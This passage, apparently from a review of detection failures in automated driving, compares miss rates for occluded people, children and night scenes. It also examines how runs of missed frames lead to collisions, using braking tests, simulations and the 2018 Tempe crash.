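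*EPSM* also scores how well the car detects its lane, because the two kinds of error can make each other worse. An undetected car in the next lane does little harm if the automated car stays in its own lane, but it becomes a serious danger if the automated car misjudges where that lane ends. The formula for combining the object score $S_o$ and the lane score $S_l$ is dominated by the worse of the two:

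$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{(1-S_o)^5 + (1-S_l)^5}{2}\right)^{1/5}$$

An object score of 0.04 and a lane score of 0.9 combine to 0.16, compared with an ordinary average of 0.47. The metric then lowers the result if a missed object lies within the wrongly detected lane, and raises it slightly if the lane detection was accurate enough to keep the car away from the object.

In one simulated crash, the perception system fails to detect a car approaching an intersection from the left. Over 28 frames, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two cars get closer. The F1 score, a standard measure that combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the system detects most of the other cars.

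This shows well what an average can hide, but it isn't evidence about which objects real detectors miss, because *EPSM* used no real detector. Its misses came from a statistical model in which the chance of detection depends on distance, and the model was designed to produce dangerous errors for the metric to find. The model leaves out the other reasons a real detector might miss dangerous objects in particular.

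### Which picture the evidence favours

In public recordings of city driving, most missed objects are harmless, and detectors find dangerous objects more reliably than others. The only concentration ratio that can be calculated directly, from the pedestrian data, is well below 1. Ceccarelli and Montecchi's results for cars support the same conclusion. Most of the misses that Kaul and colleagues classed as critical no longer count as critical under a stricter collision test, which weakens the case for the opposite view.

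But the risk can be high even when the ratio is low. Lyssenko and colleagues' detectors missed 8% to 12% of the labelled pedestrians who could, in the worst case, have collided with the car within 1.7 seconds. That miss rate would be unacceptable in a human driver, however many distant pedestrians they also missed. Some of the misses probably lasted only a frame, and a second sensor might have caught others, but the ratio doesn't measure either.

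The result also depends on low city driving speeds. At 36 km/h, a stationary object requires critical braking once it is within 15.5 metres, where detectors work best. At 68 km/h, that distance is 50 metres, the farthest that the nuScenes benchmark counts cars. At 108 km/h, it is about 120 metres. On a fast road, the dangerous objects are therefore the small, distant ones that are hardest to detect. The doubled-speed results in *Check Your Blind Spots* suggest that this effect begins well below motorway speeds.

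The recordings also contain very few real emergencies. The Waymo sample has no imminent collisions among nearly 28,000 objects, so the "dangerous" objects in these studies are mostly people and cars that an attentive driver was already dealing with. They tend to be close and in plain view, like a pedestrian on a crossing in front of a slowing car. The opposing view is about people who become dangerous because they are hard to see. A detector could miss every one of them, and a ratio calculated from ordinary traffic could still be far below 1.

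## Which conditions and which people are missed most often?

In ordinary traffic, the objects that detectors miss tend to be less dangerous, largely because many of them are far away. A pedestrian 60 metres away is hard to detect, but the car has time to brake. Occlusion and darkness also make people harder to detect, but they tend to increase the danger. An average over all pedestrians mixes these effects, so researchers also measure miss rates for separate groups, such as people in night scenes or people partly hidden behind a car. A high miss rate is most worrying in a group that is also in more danger than usual.

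### Hidden pedestrians

Annotators of the KITTI dataset graded how much of each pedestrian was visible. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, trained YOLOv8x, a general-purpose detector, on KITTI and tested it on 709 other KITTI pedestrians. The detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones.

The occluded pedestrians were also farther away, at 16.9 metres on average compared with 13.2, which could explain part of the gap. Onyenweaku and colleagues don't break the misses down by distance, but a difference of less than 4 metres seems too small to explain a ninefold increase, and 16.9 metres is still close. At 36 km/h, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to react travels 3 metres before it brakes. To stop in the remaining 13.9 metres, it must brake at 3.6 m/s², just below what Kaul and colleagues call critical.

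When the detector did find largely occluded pedestrians, about 15% of its boxes were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% for visible pedestrians. Most of these short boxes had low confidence, so a higher confidence threshold would turn many of them into misses.

Miss rates for "heavily occluded" pedestrians are hard to compare between datasets. *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) points out that someone who is 60% hidden counts as heavily occluded in CityPersons, a dataset of European street scenes, but only as partially occluded in EuroCity Persons. Many occluded people in these datasets are also distant or badly lit, so a detector may miss them for those reasons instead.

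Gilroy and colleagues collected images of 820 people with 0% to 99% of the body hidden and ran seven detectors on them to isolate the effect of occlusion. The detectors missed more people as occlusion increased. For most detectors, the number of people found began to fall sharply once more than half of the body was hidden, but for RetinaNet it did so once about 30% was hidden. Some of the obstacles were pasted into the images, which may make detection easier or harder than with real obstacles.

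An occluded pedestrian stepping out from behind a van is in danger, but one behind a railing or in a crowd on the pavement usually isn't. Neither study recorded whether the hidden pedestrians were in the car's path, so the 27% miss rate covers both people in danger and people who weren't.

### How distance can hide the effect of occlusion

Suppose most of the partly hidden pedestrians in a test set are near the car because annotators couldn't see the distant ones well enough to label them.

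| | In plain view | Partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 20 of 1,000 missed (2%) | 180 of 900 missed (20%) |
| Far | 900 of 3,000 missed (30%) | 50 of 100 missed (50%) |
| Near and far together | 920 of 4,000 missed (23%) | 230 of 1,000 missed (23%) |

Near the car, where a miss is most urgent, the detector misses hidden people ten times as often as visible ones, although occlusion seems to make no difference in the bottom row.

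Treating every near pedestrian as severe doesn't reveal the problem either. Of the 200 near pedestrians the detector misses, 180 are hidden, but the concentration ratio of 0.46 looks safe because the detector misses 10.5% of near pedestrians and 23% of all pedestrians.

Pooling results across distances can also exaggerate the effect of occlusion, and may have done so on KITTI, where the hidden pedestrians were farther away. A fair comparison requires hidden and visible pedestrians at similar distances. Lyssenko and colleagues came close to this by comparing pedestrians within each danger group, and in every group FCOS found visible pedestrians more often than hidden ones.

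### Which poses do worse

Khoshkdahan and colleagues labelled the pose of each of their 194,909 pedestrians from 17 annotated points on the body, such as ankles, hips and elbows. They then compared miss rates between poses for all eight detectors. With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so they also calculated Cohen's $h$, a measure of the size of a difference between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

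$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

A rise in the miss rate from 20% to 26%, for example, gives an $h$ of 0.14. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. At a threshold of 0.25, the averages over the eight detectors were:

| Missed more often | Missed less often | Gap in miss rate (points) | Cohen's $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle, knee or hip hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 | 0.43 to 0.55 |
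| Wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 | 0.28 to 0.32 |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden | Same point visible | 4.7 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 | 0.16 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 | 0.07 |

The gap is largest for people whose legs are hidden. This group includes many people who could be about to step into the road, such as someone standing behind a parked car with only the head and upper body showing. It also includes people in crowds and people whose near leg hides the far one. The gap varied greatly between detectors. Hiding the left ankle added 6.4 points to the miss rate of Cascade R-CNN and 32.9 points to that of YOLOv12-X.

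People crossing the road usually appear side-on, which raises the miss rate. But a person walking usually has legs apart or a bent knee, and detectors miss that pose less often. The study doesn't give miss rates for combinations of viewing angle and leg position. If the effects add up, detectors would most often miss people crossing who are side-on with their legs together, such as someone who has paused halfway across. The effects of leg position and viewing angle are all small by Cohen's measure.

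Distance doesn't explain these gaps. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated the analysis with only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, who are mostly close to the car, every gap stayed in the same direction and changed little in size.

More training on pedestrians helped with some poses but not others. After fine-tuning on CityPersons, the smaller model, YOLOv12-S, had its gap for a hidden left ankle fall from 32.7 points to 20.9, but its gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 points to 7.9. An engineer who checked only the average over all poses could overlook that the detector had become relatively worse at side views.

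### Children, gender and skin tone

The largest gap between groups of people is for children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age, 16,070 by gender and 3,513 by skin tone, using images from four sets of street scenes. They ran eight detectors, and the average miss rates were:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
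| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |

All eight detectors missed children significantly more often than adults. The concentration ratio for children, which is their miss rate divided by that of all pedestrians with an age label, is about 1.8. The ratio is about 4.5 for Faster R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the study, which missed 26.1% of children but only 5.2% of adults. The night figure for children is less certain than the others because it is based on only about 70 children.

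*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported that an earlier generation of detectors performed clearly worse on children. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, those detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children fill fewer pixels, and small objects are harder to detect. Even if this explains the gap, it doesn't make the gap less dangerous, because a car has the same time to brake for a child 15 metres away as for an adult at that distance.

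The comparison may understate the problem, because the labels cover only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible. A 1.1-metre child has to be about a third closer than a 1.75-metre adult to reach 50 pixels, so the study leaves out children at distances where it still counts adults. It also leaves out children who are partly hidden behind parked cars.

The study didn't measure positions or speeds, so we don't know whether the missed children were in more danger than other pedestrians. Children are probably more likely than adults to run into the road without looking, but a child holding a parent's hand on the pavement is in little danger.

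Gender made no significant difference overall. At night, though, the eight detectors missed women 3.4 percentage points more often than men, and the difference was significant for six of them. The study doesn't identify a cause.

The average difference in miss rate between people with lighter and darker skin was 0.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Three of the four general-purpose detectors missed people with *lighter* skin significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, and none of the four built for pedestrians showed a significant difference. With 789 people in the darker-skin group, the margin of error for a detector that misses 30% of people is roughly 3.6 points. The result therefore makes a large gap unlikely but doesn't rule out one of 2 or 3 points. It also covers only one dataset, BDD100K, because the European datasets had too few people with darker skin.

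### Searching for weak slices automatically

All these comparisons start from a suspicion about a particular group. A detector may also have weaknesses that nobody thought to check, especially in combinations such as dark clothing and partial occlusion. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, search for them in four steps:

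1. They cut each labelled pedestrian out of the image and record whether the detector found that person.
2. CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description, labels each cut-out by age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. Labels that the dataset already has, such as occlusion, are added to these.
3. A search program called SliceLine goes through every attribute and every pair of attributes, and ranks the resulting slices by their error rate and size.
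4. A correction adjusts the error rates for CLIP's mistakes.

The ranking needs to account for size because a slice of three pedestrians could easily have an error rate of 100% by chance. With $e_S$ and $n_S$ for the error rate and size of the slice, and $e$ and $n$ for those of the whole dataset, the score is

$$0.95\,\frac{e_S - e}{e} - 0.05\,\frac{n - n_S}{n_S}$$

The correction in the last step matters because a wrong label moves people between slices and blurs the difference between them. Let $p$ be the share of people labelled "young" who really are young, and $q$ the share of the others who really are not. If the observed error rates of the two groups are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the true error rate among young people is

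$$\frac{q\,e_1 - (1-p)\,e_2}{p + q - 1}$$

For example, suppose 70% of the "young" labels and 95% of the other labels are right, and the detector misses 10% of the people labelled young and 5% of the rest. The corrected miss rate for young people is then 12.3%. Gannamaneni and colleagues estimate $p$ and $q$ by hand-checking 60 cut-outs for each attribute. The formula assumes that the detector does equally well whether or not CLIP labels a person correctly. This is doubtful, since a dark, grainy cut-out is hard for both models.

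Before searching, they remove pedestrians who take up few pixels, because neither CLIP nor a person can reliably label such small pictures. Small pedestrians are also usually far away, which leaves the car more time to brake. Size affects misses so strongly that the search would otherwise return mostly slices of small pedestrians, which are already known to be hard to detect.

Filtering by pixel area is a sensible way to deal with the distance problem, but pixel area is only a rough substitute for distance. A child has a smaller box than an adult at the same distance, and a mostly hidden person may have a small box even close to the car. The filter could therefore remove some of the people who matter most. Where the dataset includes measured distances, filtering by those would avoid this.

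Gannamaneni and colleagues applied the method to a version of Faster R-CNN on BDD100K. The detector missed about 5.7% of the remaining pedestrians. Among the slices, the highest corrected miss rates were 22.1% for occluded people in sharp cut-outs and 21.0% for people in dark clothing in sharp cut-outs.

The finding that the detector does worse on sharp pictures seems odd, and it is shaky. When people checked the labels, only 48% of the "not blurry" ones and 71% of the "blurry" ones were right. The correction divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1, or 0.19, which magnifies any error in the inputs about fivefold. The finding about occluded people is more trustworthy because the occlusion labels came from the dataset itself.

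The same problem affects a result on skin colour from Cityscapes, a collection of mostly German street scenes. According to the method, a model that labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes missed 5.9% of people with dark skin, compared with 1.5% of all pedestrians. But only 55% of the people CLIP labelled as dark-skinned actually were. The result is a reason to check that model with labels made by people, but it doesn't refute the null result from Li and colleagues.

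The ranking does not take danger into account. A slice can rank first because the detector misses many people in it, even if they are all on the pavement. Adding required braking as an attribute, alongside age and clothing, would let the search include combinations such as "occluded and critical", but few datasets would have enough people in such a slice.

The search also can't find a weakness that the test images don't reveal. Onyenweaku and colleagues labelled 350 street scenes from Lagos, Nigeria, and tested a detector trained on KITTI's images of German roads. Its mean average precision was 0.88 on KITTI and 0.45 in Lagos. A detector trained on CityPersons, which is more varied, reached 0.74 on the same Lagos images. The cameras and labelling rules also differed, so the change of location doesn't explain the whole drop, but no search through KITTI's test images would have found it.

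### Darkness

Darkness has the clearest link to deaths of any condition. In the United States, 76% of the pedestrians killed in traffic in 2024 died in the dark and 20% in daylight, according to NHTSA's *Pedestrians*, a fact sheet from the federal road-safety agency. About 73% died away from intersections. GHSA's *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from the association of state road-safety offices, projects 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, which is down 7% from 2024 but still high.

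Detectors also miss more people at night. In the data from Li and colleagues, the average miss rate for adults doubled from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night. In a rough calculation that weights the day and night miss rates by the share of deaths that occur in each, the average for adults rises from 23.8% to about 33%, and the rate for Faster R-CNN rises from 5.2% to 6.7%. Those deaths involve human drivers, who also see badly in the dark, and sometimes alcohol, so the pattern might be different for automated cars.

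The size of the effect varies by detector. Faster R-CNN's miss rate for adults rose from 4.5% to 7.3%, while the rate for ALFNet, a detector built for pedestrians, rose from 26.5% to 65.1%. Training data are a likely cause, because developers often train pedestrian detectors on CityPersons, which has only daytime images.

### Emergency braking at night

Tests of automatic emergency braking, which brakes if the driver doesn't react to a pedestrian ahead, give some evidence from real cars. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested three 2023 models for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark toward an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The tests varied the mannequin's clothing and the street lighting.

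The Subaru Forester hit the mannequin in 2% of trials, the Honda CR-V in 84% and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Honda and the Mazda didn't slow down when the mannequin wore reflective strips, which make a person more visible to human drivers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the sensors may be inadequate, or that the detection software may not be robust enough to handle changes in people's appearance at night.

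The American Automobile Association ran similar tests on four newer cars, also at 40 km/h, with low-beam headlights and no street lighting at night. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) gives the number of runs in which each car avoided the mannequin:

| Car | Day, ordinary clothing | Night, ordinary clothing | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
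| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

This is a large improvement on 2019, when earlier versions of the same four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs. But the Accord gave no warning and didn't brake in any of the five runs with high-visibility clothing, the kind road workers and emergency crews wear.

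These tests measure the whole system, including the sensors, the detector, the software that decides when to brake, and the brakes, so a collision doesn't prove that the detector missed the mannequin. In both of the Tesla's daytime collisions, the car warned the driver about 2 seconds in advance, so it had detected something, but it never braked automatically. Only three of the eight night collisions with ordinary clothing happened without any warning. In the other five, the car reacted, but too late or too weakly.

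Some of the late reactions probably come from late detection. By day, the Accord warned the driver when the mannequin was 17 to 18 metres away. In the three night runs with a warning, the mannequin was only 7 to 11 metres away. At 40 km/h, the car covers the lost distance in less than a second, so a per-frame count would show a few more misses. In one of the three runs, that delay was enough to cause a collision.

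With only five runs per condition, the exact rates for each car are uncertain, and results with a mannequin may differ from results with a person. The cars also had ordinary driver-assistance systems, while many automated vehicles carry laser scanners, which supply their own light and so depend much less on headlights. Even among ordinary cars, the Camry avoided every collision at night and the Forester nearly every one, so current technology doesn't have to perform poorly in the dark.

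## When does a missed detection lead to a collision?

Missed detections lead to a collision only if they continue past the point when the car needs to start braking. A miss in a single frame seldom matters, because the tracker usually predicts the object's position from its last measured speed. Even if the tracker drops the object, a later detection may leave enough room to brake.

### Why runs matter more than the average

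Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames of a given sequence is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 90% likely, the chance is $0.1 \times 0.9^9$, or about 4%. The average miss rate in this second case is still 10% if the detector has a 1 in 90 chance of missing a pedestrian it detected in the previous frame.

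| | Independent misses | Each miss makes the next 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a run | 1.1 frames | 10 frames |
| Chance of missing ten given frames in a row | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 26 |
| Chance of at least one such run in 150 frames | About 1 in 80 million | About 46% |

Real misses are probably much closer to the right-hand column, because their causes persist from one frame to the next. Low sun, a parked van or an unusual coat looks much the same a tenth of a second later. In Argoverse 2, for example, BEVFusion missed the same car for about 16 seconds. It missed about 44% of cars on that dataset, so if its misses had been independent, the chance of missing the same car in 160 successive frames would have been about $10^{-57}$.

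### How many missed frames a car can tolerate

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) calculates which patterns of misses could cause a crash. STEAM is a model of how errors over time lead to dangerous behaviour, and MoSAFE is the method for applying it to a particular car. The method works backwards from the interruptions in braking that would cause a collision, to the tracker errors that would cause those interruptions, and then to the detector misses that could cause those tracker errors.

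In their main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) approaches a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. It should stop 5 metres short, which takes 15 seconds of gentle braking at 1 m/s². With ten frames a second, the approach lasts 150 frames. At speed $v$ and distance $d$, the car calculates the braking it needs as

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2(d-5)}$$

and applies it, up to a maximum of 8 m/s². If the vehicle ahead disappears from the tracker's output, the car behaves as though the road were clear and accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s. When the vehicle reappears, the car brakes as hard as it now has to.

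The outcome depends on when the interruptions happen as well as on how long they last. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore calculate the worst result that any given total could produce:

| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Worst possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 (no injuries) |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
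| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| Over 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 (possibly fatal) |

Converted to frames, these times mean that fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames can't cause a collision in this scenario, and fewer than 35 can't cause one of the highest severity. The threshold of 35 seems slightly too high. By the scenario's own equations, an interruption that begins 29 metres from the stationary vehicle leads to an impact at 10.3 m/s after only 3.4 seconds, or 34 frames.

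The same equations show how much the timing of the misses matters. If all the misses come at the start of the approach, the detector can miss the vehicle in 68 successive frames and the car can still stop by braking at its limit. But 20 successive misses cause a collision if they begin when the car has slowed to 2.5 m/s and is 8 metres from the vehicle. The car speeds up to 4.5 m/s during those misses and has too little room left to stop.

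Missed detections are less harmful when they are split up. In one of the paper's examples, a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment leads to an impact at 6 m/s, as do two interruptions totalling 4 seconds.

A detector can pass the threshold of 19 misses without causing a crash. If it missed every second frame, it would reach 75 misses, but a tracker that keeps an object for several frames would bridge every gap, and the car would brake normally. The tracker can't help if the misses begin before the detector has first found the vehicle, so the detector's threshold has to be as strict as the tracker's.

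Czarnecki and Kuwajima then checked the method on a complete set of driving software in a detailed simulator. They deleted the detector's output for consecutive frames at the worst moment and repeated each test 100 times. The method had predicted that up to 16 consecutive misses would be safe, including 9 that the tracker could compensate for. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused a collision every time. The prediction was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could while the other vehicle was missing from the tracker's output.

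Four extra missed frames were enough to turn no collisions into a certain collision. A small drop in average recall could therefore matter a great deal if it lengthens the longest runs of misses, but hardly at all if it only adds isolated ones. The exact thresholds apply to one car approaching one stationary vehicle at one speed. The severity classes are for belted people in the front seats of the approaching car, so an impact at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h), which counts as harmless here, could badly injure a pedestrian.

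### The situation must be dangerous too

A long run of misses does no harm if the missed car is pulling away. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, therefore estimate the collision rate $\lambda$ by multiplying the rate of perception errors $\lambda_p$ by the probability $p_S$ of being in a situation where such an error would cause a collision:

$$\lambda = \lambda_p \times p_S$$

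They add up this product for errors that make the road look safer than it is and errors that make it look more dangerous. They conclude that averaging a million hours between collisions on German motorways requires a perception error rate below $10^{-5}$.

The formula treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, so it predicts too few collisions if the concentration ratio is above 1. Oboril and colleagues can calculate the product separately for each speed range and type of road, which removes any dependence that speed or road type causes. They would need to do the same for rain, darkness and occlusion.

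*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) also accounts for how long a miss lasts. In its model, the car may detect a hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard can disappear without harm, for example if the car in front speeds up again. The car can also crash after a timely detection, for example if another driver cuts in too closely. On open road at more than 15 m/s, an overlooked hazard lasts 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it late or crashes. That is about eight frames at ten frames a second, which would be surprising if misses were independent from one frame to the next.

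### Injecting errors into a simulated car

Researchers can test the effect of persistence directly by adding errors to a simulated car's perception. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a junction without traffic lights. The automated car had to find a gap between five cars that had right of way and travelled at up to 54 km/h. The researchers ran the crossing 8,695 times without injected errors and 9,661 times with them.

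About 1% of the runs without injected errors ended in a collision. The table shows how each type of error multiplied the odds of a collision, which at such low rates are nearly the same as the probability:

| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed car | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Position rotated by a fixed angle | 2.5 |
| Phantom car | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
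| Distance wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 (not significant) |

Errors that removed a car from view were the most dangerous. The danger also depended on which car the error affected. When Nascimento and colleagues deleted or duplicated the first car in the stream, the odds were 6.1 times the baseline, but for the third car they were 0.24 times. The third car probably mattered less because of when it reached the junction, so a different traffic pattern could change this ranking.

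The effect of delaying the perception data also had a threshold here. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no detectable effect on collisions, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision.

To test the effect of persistence, the study compared intermittent errors with permanent ones. Intermittent errors had a fixed chance of occurring in each processing cycle, which lasted about 14.5 milliseconds. Permanent errors had the same chance of occurring, but could occur only at the start of the run and then lasted until the end. The chances ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so both groups had errors for about the same share of the time. Intermittent errors raised the odds of a collision to 2.3 times the baseline, and permanent errors raised them to 3.9 times.

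This is fairly direct evidence that the persistence of errors matters at a given average error rate. Only about 18% of the "permanent" runs contained an error, so the risk in those runs must have been much higher than the group's average. However, the comparison covers all six types of error, and missed cars alone might give a different ratio. The simulated control software was also simple. A tracker would probably have filled in most of the intermittent misses and widened the gap between the two groups.

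Another result makes comparisons with the baseline less certain. The closest distance between the automated car and other traffic was 1.62 metres shorter with error injection than without it when the chance of an error was 1%, and 1.77 metres shorter when it was 50%. At a chance of 1%, 99 out of 100 "permanent" runs contained no error, so errors alone can hardly explain such a large reduction. The runs with and without injection probably differed in some other way. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between permanent and intermittent errors, because both groups come from the runs with injection.

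### Collisions after a correct detection

A car can also hit something that is easy to detect. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models that turn camera images into a planned path without passing a list of detected objects to a separate planner. Four are vision-language-action models, which build on networks trained on images and text. The other two are world-action models, which build on networks that generate video.

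The benchmark starts with real recordings of cars driving at 5 to 40 km/h. It inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the recorded car would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Each model plans a path for the original scene and for the edited one, so any difference between the two plans comes from the inserted object.

An ordinary detector, trained on everyday photographs, found 99.3% of the inserted objects that were in view of the front camera. The driving models mostly failed to avoid them. These are the shares of unsafe plans when the object was 2 seconds ahead, with each model tested on the kind of data it was trained on:

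| Model | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 62% | 73% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 82% | 73% |
| AutoVLA | 99% | 96% |
| ReCogDrive | 99% | 98% |
| DriveWAM | 98% | 94% |
| SimWAM | 99% | 98% |

A plan counts as unsafe if it leads to a collision for which the car is at fault or, for the last four models, if it leaves the drivable area. Braking at 8 m/s² could have prevented every collision with an object at least one second ahead. The models often barely adjusted their plans. For example, when a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans changed by less than 5 centimetres on average.

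The detector was not part of any of these models, so its result shows only that the objects were easy to see, and the driving models may still have failed to recognise them. There is good evidence that the two Alpamayo models usually did recognise the pedestrians. Both write out their reasoning before planning a path, and for the vast majority of inserted pedestrians the text mentioned the person and called for slowing or stopping. But the paths they planned usually included too little braking. Even when Theodoridis and colleagues replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with an instruction to stop immediately, more than half of its plans ended in a collision.

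When the inserted car was stationary, Alpamayo 1.5 described it as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%. Both models seem biased toward describing a car ahead as moving, and a model that detects the car but misjudges its speed will also brake too late.

ReCogDrive doesn't output explanations of its plans, so the evidence about it is less direct. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part that plans the path, using edited scenes in which the correct response was to brake, and left the part that interprets images unchanged. Across all the inserted objects, making the object visible increased the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards. The unchanged part must therefore already have contained much of the information needed to recognise a blocked road.

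Poor image editing can't explain the failures either. The test used 308 unedited images of real stationary vehicles and changed only the driving speed given to the model. With 1.5 seconds left before a collision, braking at 3 m/s² or less would have been enough to avoid it, but at most 1% of the plans from the three models tested were safe.

These percentages aren't crash rates, because the benchmark scores a single four-second plan, while a real car replans several times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer to the object. But a car can fail to respond to objects more often than its detector misses them.

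### The Tempe crash

The best-documented example on a real road is the collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board published a record of what the car's software had detected. The last column below applies the braking formula used for missed objects earlier, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and treats Herzberg as a stationary obstacle:

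| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's response | Required braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, outside the car's path | About 2 m/s² |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and "other" | Predicts no movement, or movement along the next lane | 2 to 4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicts no movement | About 4.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Plans to steer around the object | About 9 m/s² |
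| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognises a collision course and waits one second | About 11 m/s² |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | No longer avoidable |

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when it first detected her, and it had around 110 metres to stop, so gentle braking would have been enough. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

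Uber had added the one-second wait to keep false alarms from causing emergency braking. By the time the software recognised the danger, the car could not have stopped in time even with the hardest braking possible on a dry road, and the wait used up most of the remaining time. The safety driver was supposed to intervene but had been looking at a phone, and the Board named this distraction as the probable cause.

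Whether this counts as a missed detection depends on the scoring rule. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact if any box on her is enough, but it missed her throughout if the box must have the right class, because it never classified her as a pedestrian. The actual failure was that the software never combined its detections into the path of a person walking across the road, which neither rule measures.

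### Why crash files can't give a miss rate

Investigations like this one explain how a failure happened, but not how often such failures occur. Most crash reports contain far less detail. Nascimento and colleagues analysed 6,320 reports that manufacturers and operators of automated and driver-assistance systems had to submit to the US road-safety agency between 2021 and 2025. The reports don't include how far the vehicles drove or in what conditions. Proportions also depend on which reports are counted. Crashes at intersections made up 18% of the reports, but 35% after the study excluded vehicles that were stationary, parking or reversing, or whose movement was unknown.

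Calculating a miss rate requires counting the dangerous objects the car detected as well as those it missed, but crash reports rarely include successful detections or harmless misses. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 dangerous objects and misses 100 of them, a miss rate of 1%. Twenty of those misses end in a crash, and so do ten encounters in which the car detected the object. Two-thirds of the 30 crash reports then involve a miss, far above the actual miss rate. If the fleet had met a million dangerous objects, with the same 100 misses and 30 crashes, the crash reports would be identical, but the miss rate would be 0.01%.

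## Why is it hard to verify that detectors do not fail systematically on high-risk inputs?

Testers can't calculate a miss rate for dangerous objects from crash reports, so they have to collect their own data on encounters with these objects. But severe encounters are rare, and a few of them provide little evidence about the miss rate.

### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of severe objects, and the result of each encounter is independent of the others. The probability of $n$ encounters without a single miss is then $(1-p)^n$. A clean result rules out, with 95% confidence, every value of $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

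$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. So 300 clean encounters show that the miss rate is below 1%, and it takes 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single miss raises the 3 in the formula to 4.7.

A good detector can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 0.1% and the true miss rate is half that, the detector gets through 3,000 encounters without a miss only 22% of the time. To pass 80% of the time, it needs a miss rate about one-thirteenth of the limit.

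Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, review how ISO 21448 applies the same reasoning to road tests. If $A$ is the highest acceptable number of dangerous events per kilometre, the car has to drive

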